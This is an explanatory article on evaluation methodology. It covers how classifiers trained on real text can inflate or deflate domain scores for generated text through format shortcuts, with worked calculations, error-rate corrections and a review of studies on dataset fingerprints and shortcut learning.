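# Domain classifiers as judges of generated text: format shortcuts and their remedies

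## Scoring generated text with a classifier trained on real text

A text classifier is a program trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories, such as medical papers and all other papers. Researchers who study language models also use classifiers to grade generated text. They train a classifier on real text from a domain such as medicine or film reviewing, run it on text that a model has generated, and report how much of that text it classifies as belonging to the domain. A classifier used this way is a domain judge, and the result is a domain score. The method can mislead because real texts from one domain tend to look alike as well as cover similar subjects. If the classifier learns the look, a generated text with the right look and the wrong subject scores well.

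In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to write a plausible research abstract, without naming a field, and trained it to produce text resembling 5,000 real biomedical abstracts. They then needed a domain score to say what fraction of its output was biomedical. Many different abstracts would have been equally good, so they had no ground truth, meaning a trusted label or reference answer, to check each one against. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, to make the judgment. The older approach is to train a classifier.

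### Building a domain judge

Bou and colleagues collected positive examples by searching Google Scholar with keywords from biology and medicine, having a language model extract each paper's title and abstract, and looking up the titles in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, to confirm the field. They kept abstracts of 200 to 350 words and removed duplicates. A trained classifier would also need negative examples, such as abstracts from physics and economics. The choice matters because training favours whatever separates the two sets. If the biomedical abstracts came from one website and the rest from another, the classifier might tell them apart by differences between the websites.

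The content of a text is its subject, claims and information. Its format is its layout and markup, including line breaks, lists, headings, spacing, punctuation style and length. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is meant to capture. For example, many medical journals require abstracts with headings such as "Methods" and "Results", so a judge could do well on medical abstracts by detecting the headings alone. Bou and colleagues removed one such shortcut by collapsing all line breaks and repeated spaces, so that real and generated abstracts alike ran on a single line. This is an example of normalisation, a rule-based edit that gives all texts the same format without changing the words. Their edit did not equalise length, so adding negative examples without the same 200-to-350-word limit would give the classifier a new shortcut.

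For the classifier itself, researchers often start from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and train it further on the labelled texts. For each text x the trained network produces one number per category, here z₁ for "biomedical" and z₀ for "other". The softmax function turns these into a probability:

p(x) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₀)

The builder then tests the classifier on real texts from the same sources that were kept out of training. The held-out accuracy is the share of these texts it classifies correctly. Keeping texts out takes care when some of them share content. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) describes a BERT classifier for separating human-written from machine-written abstracts of Japanese research grants. The data for a project could include the original abstract and two machine-written versions with the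 same research content. A random split could have put one version in the training set and another in the test set, making the test too easy. The study therefore kept all texts from a project together, divided the data into five parts, and tested on each part a classifier trained on the other four.

Such a test can be summarised by accuracy, F1 or AUC. Suppose the held-out set contains 100 biomedical abstracts and 100 others, and the judge accepts 90 of the biomedical ones and 20 of the others. It is right on 170 of 200 abstracts, so its accuracy is 85%. Its recall, the share of biomedical abstracts that it accepts, is 0.90. Its precision, the share of accepted abstracts that are biomedical, is 90 out of 110, or 0.82. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.86 here. F1 is useful when one category is rare and a classifier could reach high accuracy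 by never choosing it. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the rate of false acceptances. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen biomedical abstract receives a higher p(x) than a randomly chosen other one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Unlike accuracy and F1, AUC does not depend on the acceptance threshold.

Finally the builder runs the judge over n generated texts and reports a domain score, in one of two forms. With an acceptance threshold t, usually 0.5, they are:

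share accepted = (number of texts with p(x) ≥ t) / n

mean probability = (p(x₁) + p(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)) / n

If a classifier assigns four abstracts probabilities of 0.98, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.04, the share accepted is 0.75 and the mean probability is 0.62. The doubtful third abstract counts as a full success in the share but only as 0.55 in the mean. However, the mean relies on the classifier's probabilities being accurate, and a neural network that outputs 0.9 is not necessarily right nine times in ten.

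### Corpus resemblance and its successors

*Attribute Alignment* (Yu, Yu and Sagae, 2021) is an early example of the mean-probability form. It steers the language model GPT-2 towards positive or negative sentiment, using as training data the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labelled sentences from film reviews. The model could therefore learn to write like a film review as well, even from a prompt such as "The potato". To measure this, Yu, Yu and Sagae trained a BERT classifier on 2,000 examples from each of three corpora: the film reviews, the news collection AG News, and DBpedia, which holds definitions of entities from Wikipedia. The classifier was 99.3% accurate. Their "corpus resemblance" score is the probability it assigns to a generated sentence coming from the corpus used for steering, so a lower score is better.

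Unmodified GPT-2 scored 18.31%, and a version with all its weights fine-tuned on the reviews scored 92.24%. The paper's preferred method scored 24.05%, close to the unmodified model, while its simplest variant scored 59.13%. The gap between the unmodified and fine-tuned models is in the expected direction and is wide enough to be hard to dismiss.

Smaller differences in the classifier's scores are less reliable. The classifier rated text from GeDi, a rival steering method, as slightly more review-like than text from Yu and colleagues' method (26.31% against 24.05%). Human raters ranked the two in the opposite order, giving GeDi 1.44 and Yu and colleagues' method 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. Selection may account for some of the disagreement, because Yu and colleagues showed the raters only the sentence that best expressed the target sentiment for each prompt, whereas the classifier's average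 covered all the sentences.

The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the classifier had three categories and no "none of these". Even a sentence about potatoes that resembled none of the corpora had its probability divided among them, so a score of 18% does not mean that 18% of the sentences read like film reviews. The 99.3% does not show what the classifier had learned either, since the three corpora differ in subject, tone and sentence shape. Yu and colleagues suspected that it scored strongly emotional sentences as film reviews, whatever their subject.

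Liu and Koehn (2026), in *RT-SFT*, use the other form of the score. They train a language model to rewrite sentences in a given style. To make the training data, they translate in-style sentences into Chinese or German and back, which flattens the style, and the model learns to reverse the process. For each of four styles (expert medical prose, Shakespearean English, formal English and non-toxic text), they train a BERT classifier on real examples and report how often it labels the rewritten sentences as in-domain.

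They also ran each classifier on the input sentences before any rewriting, which takes almost no extra work. The medical classifier accepted 10.7% of these inputs, the formality classifier 14.9%, and the Shakespeare classifier 0.9%. The best medical result in their main comparison, 79.7%, should therefore be compared with the 10.7% baseline. Without this check, an evaluator cannot tell how much of a score is due to the generating model.

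### Reference texts, prompted models and human readers

There are at least three alternatives to a domain judge for grading generated text. The oldest is to compare the output with a reference text, typically by counting shared word sequences, as the BLEU metric does. This requires a reference for every output, and it can favor text that hasn't been changed at all, as in Liu and Koehn's main comparison, where the original medical inputs had a higher BLEU score than any system's rewriting. The method works worst for open-ended writing, because a few references cannot represent all the acceptable answers. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists a rank correlation between BLEU and human judgments of about 0.20 on a machine translation benchmark and about −0.01 on one for story generation. A domain judge needs examples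 of the domain, but not a reference for each output.

A prompted language model judge, like the one that graded the biomedical abstracts, follows written instructions and needs no training set. Editing the prompt changes the criterion, and the model can give reasons for its verdict, but it has its own biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position in a pair. Lan and colleagues rate the agreement of such judges with people as strong and their cost as "huge". They rate trained metrics "moderate" on both and warn that these metrics are tied to particular tasks. Most of those metrics predict quality rather than domain, so the ratings apply only loosely to domain judges.

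Human rating remains the standard for checking other measures, but it is expensive and hard to reproduce. *DoCoGen* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2022) divides the work in a typical way, using people to rate a sample and a classifier to screen output in bulk. It rewrites a text from one domain to fit another, for example by turning a complaint about a kitchen knife into one about an iPod. Five readers rated 60 rewritten reviews and found 93% relevant to the intended domain, compared with 99% of genuine reviews. The classifier, trained on human-written text, filtered out every rewrite that it assigned to the wrong domain.

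The rewritings were meant as training data for other classifiers, so the filter's usefulness could be measured. The filter raised the average accuracy of sentiment classifiers on unseen domains from 82.1% to 82.8%. It slightly worsened results on a second task, recognising what people want when they post a message in a technical forum. Many of those messages had no clear domain to begin with, and Calderon and colleagues think the filter removed too many of them.

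People usually accept these faults because small classifiers are fast. *IHC-LLMiner* (2025), a study of how to find reports of tumour tests among PubMed abstracts, timed several models on 200 abstracts. BiomedBERT, a small classifier pretrained on biomedical text, took 2.1 seconds and was right 84.0% of the time. Phi-3, a general language model, took 28.3 seconds and was right 63.5% of the time. At BiomedBERT's speed, the study's full collection of 107,759 abstracts would take about 19 minutes. But the most accurate model was a fine-tuned version of Google's larger Gemma-2, at 91.5%, and the researchers used it for the full collection. A small classifier's scores are also repeatable, because it gives the same text the same score as long as nobody changes its weights, and another laboratory with a copy can confirm the result.

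### The assumption that errors carry over

A held-out test measures how often a domain judge accepts real texts from the domain and how often it wrongly accepts real texts from elsewhere. Using the judge's scores to evaluate generated text assumes that both rates stay the same when the author is a machine. Even high held-out accuracy cannot support that assumption, because every text in the test is real. Generated text can also have one feature without another that nearly always accompanies it in real text, such as the headings of a clinical abstract without a clinical subject. If the judge relied on the headings, it will accept these off-topic texts and the domain score will be too high.

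The direct way to check whether a classifier trained on real text works on generated text is to label some generated text by hand. Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, did this for a related kind of classifier, which sorts sentences of fiction by how they present physical space. Its categories include action in a place, atmosphere, and "no space" for sentences without any spatial reference. They tested two classifiers, one for English and one for German, both trained on human-written fiction. Two annotators labelled 600 sentences from stories by four language models, and the classifiers matched the agreed labels 78.0% of the time. The annotators had agreed with each other on 79.2% of sentences, so on average the classifiers did about as well as could be expected.

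Accuracy varied widely around the average. For German stories, it was 85.3% on those generated by GPT 4.1 and 62.7% on those generated by Mistral 3.2, a smaller open model. Mistral sometimes produced malformed sentences that looked spatial but made no sense. The annotators marked these as "no space", but the classifiers, trained on well-formed prose, tended to give them a spatial label.

Recall for "no space" fell from 0.90 in English and 0.93 in German on human fiction to 0.586 on the generated sentences. Rohrbacher and colleagues accept that this inflates their measure of how much space the models describe. The drop is probably smaller than it looks, because their precision and recall figures imply that the sample had 120 sentences for each of the five labels the classifiers assigned, and ordinary stories do not divide so evenly. If half the sentences in a story were labeled "no space",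 the same error rates would give a recall of roughly 0.85.

That correction does not affect the difference between GPT 4.1 and Mistral 3.2, because both models were sampled in the same way. The same classifier misclassified one in seven German sentences from GPT 4.1 and more than one in three from Mistral. When an evaluator ranks several models with a single judge, the judge's errors may therefore account for part of the gap between their scores.

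## How a format cue raises the score: a worked calculation

A judge can make more mistakes on one generator's text than on another's, as the classifiers of fictional space did with Mistral 3.2 and GPT 4.1. Format is one possible cause. If the judge relies on a format cue that some generators produce more often than others, a worse generator can score higher than a better one, even when the judge is nearly perfect on real text.

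### Why training picks up the cue

*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) describes a stored document as a pair of a content c and the operator f that produced the stored copy, f(c). Operators include PDF conversion, scanning, transcription and rewriting by a language model. For example, the 1851 printer of *Moby-Dick* set em dashes, one later transcriber replaced them with 1,714 double hyphens, and another changed them back. A model in training receives only f(c), whereas a domain label such as "biomedical" describes c.

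The operator becomes a cue when it differs between categories. Freeburg measured structural markup, such as heading marks and list markers, in thirteen public text collections. In a collection of PDFs converted by a vision model, only 15% of long stretches of text had no such markup, compared with 89% in C4, a collection of web pages. If a classifier were trained on medical papers from the first collection and other texts from the second, markup would be a strong cue.

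A classifier is trained by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, usually −log p for each training text, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Suppose that every in-domain text has the domain's format, such as headings, and no other text does. The training data then contain only two of the four possible combinations of content and format: the right subject with headings, and other subjects without them. Because the loss depends only on the classifier's output for these two combinations, a rule that recognises the subject and a rule that detects headings can reach the same loss. The data don't determine how the classifier treats the other two combinations, which are the wrong subject with headings and the right subject without them.

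Held-out texts from the same sources lack the same two combinations. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) studies fake-news and sarcasm detection, with text length as the cue. It notes that the usual random split cannot reveal a shortcut because the shortcut is "equally present in both splits".

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped many such failures under the name "shortcut learning" and illustrated them with a toy example, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer indicated the shape. Shape would have worked equally well on the training pictures,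 and so would the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller.

Researchers had already met the problem in natural language inference, where a program reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis follows from it, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read image captions and wrote a hypothesis for each label. They tended to use words such as "nobody" or "never" in contradictions and to write longer sentences for neutral hypotheses. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the correct label depends on the premise, the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label.

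Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into the examples this classifier got right and those it got wrong. DIIN, one of the strongest models of the time, read both sentences and scored 93.4% on the first group but 72.7% on the second. Part of the gap may exist because examples that one classifier gets wrong are harder for any classifier. *UNMASK* (2026) tested the cues more directly by editing them out of texts from a related dataset, MultiNLI. Removing word overlap between premise and hypothesis lowered the predicted probability of "follows" by about 15 percentage points, and both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, relied on the overlap. Three cues for contradiction affected only BERT, so two judges trained on the same texts may rely on different shortcuts.

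### Why the easier feature tends to win

When two features predict the label equally well, networks tend to rely on the one that is easier to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on objects whose colour and shape both determined the label. After training, they could recover colour from the networks' internal activity almost perfectly, but shape much less well. Colour had been easier to recover even before training, and in some layers training made shape harder to recover. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports a more extreme result on data in which every feature predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling all the complex features left the networks' AUC at 1.00, while scrambling only the simplest one reduced it to about 0.5.

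A model can rely too heavily on a feature that is easy to extract, even when another feature is more reliable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. In one of the paper's artificial datasets, the intended feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the shortcut matched it 85% of the time but had 64 times the amplitude in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was small in linear models and larger in deeper networks.

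More data helps only if the cue sometimes fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule that takes L bits to state, the cost is

total cost = L + N × D

where N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule needs because it predicts less well than the best possible rule. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a heading detector takes 100 bits to state and a rule for recognising biomedical content takes 10,000. If the content rule is the best possible and the headings cost 0.1 extra bits per text, the content rule becomes cheaper after 99,000 texts. If the headings predict the label perfectly, D is zero for both rules and the heading detector stays cheaper however many texts the evaluator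 collects from the same sources. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured handwritten digits, where the networks switched between features about as it predicts.

Most of this evidence comes from images or artificial data, whereas a judge built on BERT has already learned a lot about words in pretraining. According to earlier work summarised in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), a feature's influence on a language model depends both on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and on the evidence in the fine-tuning data. Medical vocabulary, like format, is probably easy for BERT to extract. Format therefore need not always displace subject matter, and many judges probably use both.

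### Two generators and one judge

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the judge relies on both content and format. It accepts 98% of texts that have both the domain's content and its format, 70% of those with only the format, 40% of those with only the content, and 2% of those with neither. The real texts used for training and testing have either both the domain's content and its format or neither. The judge therefore accepts 98% of real in-domain texts and 2% of the others, so its held-out accuracy is 98%.

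The judge now scores text from two generators. Generator A writes in-domain content 30% of the time and uses the domain's format 95% of the time. For generator B, the figures are 80% and 10%. Content and format are independent in each generator, so the share of A's texts with both in-domain content and the domain's format is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. Each combination's contribution to the score is its share multiplied by the judge's acceptance rate for that combination.

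| Combination | Judge accepts | Share of A's texts | Adds to A's score | Share of B's texts | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content and format | 98% | 28.5% | 27.9% | 8% | 7.8% |
| Format only | 70% | 66.5% | 46.6% | 2% | 1.4% |
| Content only | 40% | 1.5% | 0.6% | 72% | 28.8% |
| Neither | 2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.4% |
| Domain score | | | 75.2% | | 38.4% |

Generator A scores about 75% and generator B about 38%, although B is on topic far more often. Most of A's score comes from off-topic texts in the right format. The judge correctly classifies only 52% of A's texts and 55% of B's, compared with 98% of real texts.

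For any generator whose content and format are independent, the table reduces to one formula. If u is the share of texts with in-domain content and v the share with in-domain format, then

score = 0.02 + 0.38u + 0.68v − 0.10uv

Going from no texts in the right format to all of them adds between 58 and 68 percentage points to the score, depending on u, while going from no texts on topic to all of them adds between 28 and 38. If B's developers put 95% of its texts in the domain's format and changed nothing else, its score would rise from 38% to 89%. A's developers would have to raise its share of in-domain content from 30% to 80% to reach 89%, which would raise its score by only 14 points.

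### Correcting for known error rates

There is a standard correction for a classifier's errors, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for prompted language model judges. Let θ be the true share of in-domain texts. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for the judge's recall, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other texts that it accepts. The expected score is

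score = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

and solving for θ gives

θ = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting the scores with the rates from real text, 0.98 and 0.02, gives (0.7515 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 76% for A and (0.384 − 0.02) / 0.96 = 38% for B, while the true shares are 30% and 80%. The correction barely changes the scores because the judge made almost no errors on real text.

The judge accepts 2% of real off-topic texts but 66.6% of the off-topic texts that A generates, because 95% of A's have the domain's format (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.666). For B, the false positive rate is 8.8%, but the true positive rate is only 45.8%, because most of B's in-domain texts lack the format.

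Lee and colleagues assume that the judge accepts positive texts at the same rate in the labelled set and the test set, and likewise negative texts, even if the proportion of positive texts differs. That assumption fails here. They warn that differences in length or style can break it. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, compared methods for estimating the share of each class in a collection. Many methods that handled a change in the proportions failed under other kinds of change, and none handled all of them.

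Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a real example in which correcting the scores increased the error. Two prompted judges marked answers by the language models Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 than for Qwen 2.5. These judges marked correctness, and format may not have caused their errors, but the same arithmetic applies to a domain judge.

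One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each generator. In the invented example, this recovers the true rates: (0.7515 − 0.666) / (0.951 − 0.666) is 30% for A, and the same calculation gives 80% for B. But it requires labelling a sample of each generator's output by hand, and the small denominator magnifies sampling error. In a labelled sample of 100 off-topic texts from A, the judge would be expected to accept about 67. If it happened to accept 71, the estimate for A would fall from 30% to 17%. Fiedler had the same problem with separate rates for the biology answers. With one of the judges, the 95% interval for the difference between the models ran from −64 to +53 points.

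Lee and colleagues also suggest grouping texts by a feature such as length, correcting the score within each group and combining the results. Grouping by format would work in the example because the judge's rates are stable within each group (98% and 70% for texts with the format, 40% and 2% for texts without it). The evaluator would still need labelled texts that have only the format and others that have only the content, and the real texts include neither kind.

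### A less accurate classifier that makes a better judge

Now take a second invented judge that ignores format. It accepts 90% of texts with in-domain content and 8% of all others. On a held-out set with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is (90% + 92%) / 2 = 91%, below the first judge's 98%.

The judge gives A a score of 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 33% and B a score of 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.08 = 74%. The ranking is right, and each score is within seven points of the truth. The standard correction, which uses only the rates from real text, recovers the true values of (0.326 − 0.08) / 0.82 = 30% for A and (0.736 − 0.08) / 0.82 = 80% for B. The judge is right about 91% of A's texts and 90% of B's, so its held-out accuracy is a fair guide to its accuracy on both generators.

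In this case the less accurate classifier is the better judge, so an evaluator who chose between the two by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one. It is better because its error rates stay the same from one source of text to another. A classifier that was less accurate because of poor training or too little data would not have this advantage. The section "Training the judge on rewritten text" covers how to make a judge ignore format.

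In real datasets too, a classifier that is more accurate on familiar data can be less accurate on unfamiliar data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) trained thousands of classifiers on Camelyon17, a set of tissue scans from several hospitals. Up to a point, the classifiers that did better on scans like those in training also did better on unfamiliar ones. Past that point, the relation reversed. They found inverse patterns to varying degrees in four of five further datasets. Several earlier studies had found that the two kinds of accuracy usually rise together. Teney and colleagues attribute that finding partly to milder differences between the datasets and partly to too narrow a selection of models. Held-out accuracy is therefore often a reasonable guide to accuracy on new data, but it is unreliable when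 the training data contain a strong shortcut and the new data break it.

### When scores come out too high or too low

A format cue inflates a domain score only if the judge uses the cue and the generator produces it without the content. In the example, the judge accepts 70% of off-topic texts with the right format instead of 2%, and such texts make up 66.5% of A's output. The inflation is the increase in the acceptance rate times the share of such texts, 0.68 × 0.665, or about 45 percentage points, so it is zero if either factor is zero.

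The second condition depends on how the generator combines content and format, as well as on how often it produces each. Suppose a third generator also writes in-domain content 30% of the time but uses the domain's format for exactly those texts. The first judge would give it 0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.02 = 31%, and the standard correction would return 30%. A judge that relies on format can therefore be accurate for a generator that pairs format with content as real authors do. An evaluator cannot tell from the score alone whether a generator does so. An evaluator can more easily test whether the judge uses the cue, by changing the format of a text and scoring it again, as in "Detectors of machine-written abstracts that read line breaks".

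The same judge often rejects good content in an unfamiliar format. B's on-topic texts without the format make up 72% of its output, and the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 98%, which lowers B's score by 42 points. A model that explains a disease correctly in conversational paragraphs could therefore score lower than one that puts clinical headings over nonsense. Geirhos and colleagues describe both errors in image recognition. Networks missed a cow on a beach because they associated cows with grass, and a network might label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep".

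The two errors can also cancel. If half of a generator's texts had in-domain content and, independently, half had in-domain format, the first judge would give the generator a score of 52.5%, close to the true 50%. But it would be wrong about a third of the individual texts, accepting 70% of the off-topic ones that have the right format and rejecting 60% of the on-topic ones that lack it.

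## Classifiers that recognise web datasets, and what they say of model output

The judge in the worked example relied on format because its training data allowed it to. In *Measuring Bias of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Bias Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) measured how much a real classifier can learn from layout, wording and subject. They then ran their classifiers on generated text whose origin they knew, which evaluators can rarely do.

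The study used seven text datasets for pretraining language models, including C4, FineWeb, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline. All seven consist of web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. Their makers prepared them in much the same way, by extracting the text, dropping pages that were not in English or looked like junk, and removing duplicates. Some also used a trained model to select the better pages. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, the version of the study that appeared at NeurIPS 2025, calls the remaining differences between the datasets "fingerprints".

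### Telling the collections apart

The classifier was a small language model with 160 million parameters. Mansour and Heckel replaced its last layer with one that scores each collection, trained it on 160 million tokens (words or parts of words) per collection, and tested it on 8,192 unseen pages from each. It distinguished C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. With five collections, its accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 20% by chance. Model size made little difference: the accuracies of models with 25 million and 410 million parameters were within 0.6 points of each other. BERT, the usual starting point for a domain judge, did about as well as the 160-million-parameter model.

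People were much less accurate than the classifier. Two machine learning researchers looked through several pages from C4 and FineWeb, then labelled 100 more, taking an hour and a half on average. They averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier reached about 88% on the same two collections. The classifier had trained on more than 200,000 pages from each collection, and people might do better with that much practice. But an evaluator who reads a few examples from each side of a training set could easily miss a difference that a classifier will find.

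DCLM-Baseline was the easiest collection to recognise. In two-way tests, classifiers distinguished it from each of the other six with 97.0% to 99.2% accuracy. Mansour and Heckel trace this to resiliparse, the program that DCLM's makers used to extract text from web pages, which very often inserts a blank line between sentences. According to Freeburg, they chose resiliparse because it was eight times faster than trafilatura and gave equally good results on benchmarks.

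Mansour and Heckel did not repeat the DCLM test with the blank lines removed, so the explanation is based on inspecting the pages. Another of their results supports it. FineWeb-Edu is a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, so its subject matter differs but its extraction program is the same. The classifier told the two apart only 78.1% of the time, compared with 99.2% for DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb.

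C4 and FineWeb also differ in layout. C4's makers kept only lines that ended in a full stop or similar mark, which removed headings, as Freeburg points out. FineWeb's makers extracted text with trafilatura, which includes list markers in its output. A bulleted list is therefore probably a clue that a page comes from FineWeb, whatever the list is about.

### Separating layout from wording and subject

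To find out which features of the texts the classifier could use, Mansour and Heckel altered the C4 and FineWeb texts in several ways. For three of the tests, they had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, rewrite the texts. The close rewrite went sentence by sentence, with instructions to keep the layout. For the free rewrite, they asked the model to keep only the length and the accuracy of the content. For the plain rewrite, they gave the same instructions as for the free one, but also asked the model to avoid new lines, paragraphs and lists unless they were important or appropriate for readability.

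In another test, they used rules to strip the layout, removing line breaks, list markers, tabs and extra spaces to leave each page as a single block of text. Finally, they reduced each page to a count of how many times each word appeared.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy, C4 against FineWeb | Average length in tokens (C4, FineWeb) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% | 425, 621 |
| Close rewrite | 83.2% | 436, 627 |
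| Free rewrite | 79.5% | 408, 580 |
| Plain rewrite | 66.0% | 371, 489 |
| Layout stripped by rule | 72.4% | not given |
| Word counts only | 63.5% | not given |

For each row, Mansour and Heckel trained a new classifier on the altered texts. The accuracies therefore measure how much evidence of origin survives the alteration, not how much the original classifier relied on what the alteration removed, because a retrained classifier can switch to another cue. To measure reliance, they would have had to keep the original classifier and test it on format counterfactuals, which are copies of a text that differ from it only in format. Its accuracy on those could have fallen below 72.4%.

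The close rewrite lowered accuracy by only 4.2 points, so the exact wording is not essential to classification. But it kept most of the vocabulary. In the paper's example, a question about relativity, the close rewrite replaced a few words and kept the numbered sub-questions on their own lines. The free rewrite condensed that text and changed some line breaks, so its lower accuracy reflects changes to both wording and layout.

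Adding the request for plain text lowered accuracy by another 13.5 points. Most of that loss is probably due to layout, but the request also shortened the texts, FineWeb's more than C4's. FineWeb texts were 42% longer than C4 texts after the free rewrite and 32% longer after the plain one, which made length a weaker clue.

Stripping formatting by rule measures the effect of layout more cleanly, because it leaves the words and their order unchanged. It lowered accuracy by 15 points, from 37 points above chance to 22. This 40% drop in the margin above chance does not establish layout's share of the evidence. Layout and wording may point to the same answer on many pages, in which case removing either one changes little. Mansour and Heckel did not report a surface probe, a simple classifier given only format and length features, which would have shown how accurately a classifier could work from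 layout alone.

The word counts come closer to the opposite test. They discard layout and word order, so "I like apples but not bananas" and "I like bananas but not apples" have identical counts. An accuracy of 63.5% means the two collections differ in vocabulary, but this may reflect style or subject, since a page about football uses football words. Counts also tend to be higher for longer texts.

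To examine subject matter directly, Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini sort a random sample from each collection into 13 categories, such as science, education and advertising. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb had similar mixes. The collections built with a trained filter contained much less advertising, and FineWeb-Edu had more science and education.

They did not calculate how well a classifier could do from these categories alone, but the upper limit follows from a standard formula. Let D be half the sum of the absolute differences between the two collections' shares in each category. With equal numbers of texts from both, a classifier that knew only the category could reach at most

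best accuracy = 1/2 + D/2

This limit would equal the 72.4% that remained after stripping only if D were 0.45, meaning that 45% of one collection's pages would have to change category to match the other's mix. Mansour and Heckel describe the mixes of C4 and FineWeb as comparable, so broad subject can explain only a small part of the result. Finer differences within a category could explain more.

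### The same experiment on chat logs

Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, repeated the experiment on seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots, controlling more tightly for subject matter. They first deleted obvious markers, such as the placeholders that replace people's names in 28% of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A classifier given only the users' messages identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% by chance.

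The classifier was 72.5% accurate on three of the collections, and putting the markers back raised this to 78.7%. Converting all the messages to lower case made almost no difference. A classifier given only the number of messages and words was 38.8% accurate, compared with 33.3% by chance, so length was a weak clue here.

Suh and Chang then had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 label each conversation in three of the collections by topic, what the user was trying to do, and how the user followed up. For each pair of collections, they selected subsets with the same proportions of these labels and similar numbers of messages and tokens. Classifiers trained on the matched subsets were 74.9% to 83.2% accurate, only 3 to 6 points below those trained on the unmatched data.

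The formula for the upper limit helps explain why matching did so little. LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share, differed by 13 points in what their users were trying to do (D = 0.13). A classifier given only that label could have reached at most 56.5% accuracy, but the one trained on the messages reached 83.4%. Some of the difference that the labels miss may still be content, since Suh and Chang note that their labels do not cover every difference in meaning.

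### Applying the classifiers to generated text

Mansour and Heckel next took a classifier they had trained on real pages from RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and used it to judge text from three models. These were Falcon-7B, DCLM-7B and FineWeb-Edu-1.8B, each trained on only one of the collections. Mansour and Heckel generated 8,192 texts per model. To avoid suggesting a subject, they started each text with a single token, drawn from those that begin pages in the model's training collection.

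The classifier matched 89.2% of these generated texts to the right collection, compared with 89.8% of real pages, so its accuracy as a judge carried over from real to generated text, at least on average. It was not trained on generated text, so it could not have learned the quirks of the three models. When Mansour and Heckel trained a classifier on the models' output instead, accuracy rose to 95.6%, probably because it could then use those quirks as clues.

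Other classifiers distinguished each model's output from the pages of its own training collection with about 90% accuracy. A judge can therefore stay accurate on text that differs detectably from its training data, as long as the differences do not affect the cues it uses. The malformed sentences from Mistral 3.2 misled the classifiers of fictional space because they affected the cues those classifiers used.

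Instruction tuning made the models' output harder to classify. A two-way classifier for RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline was 99.0% accurate on real pages and 97.4% accurate on text from the two base models. Accuracy fell to 89.1% on text from the versions that their developers had instruction-tuned, even though each prompt was still a single token. Ordinary questions would probably make the output even less like web pages.

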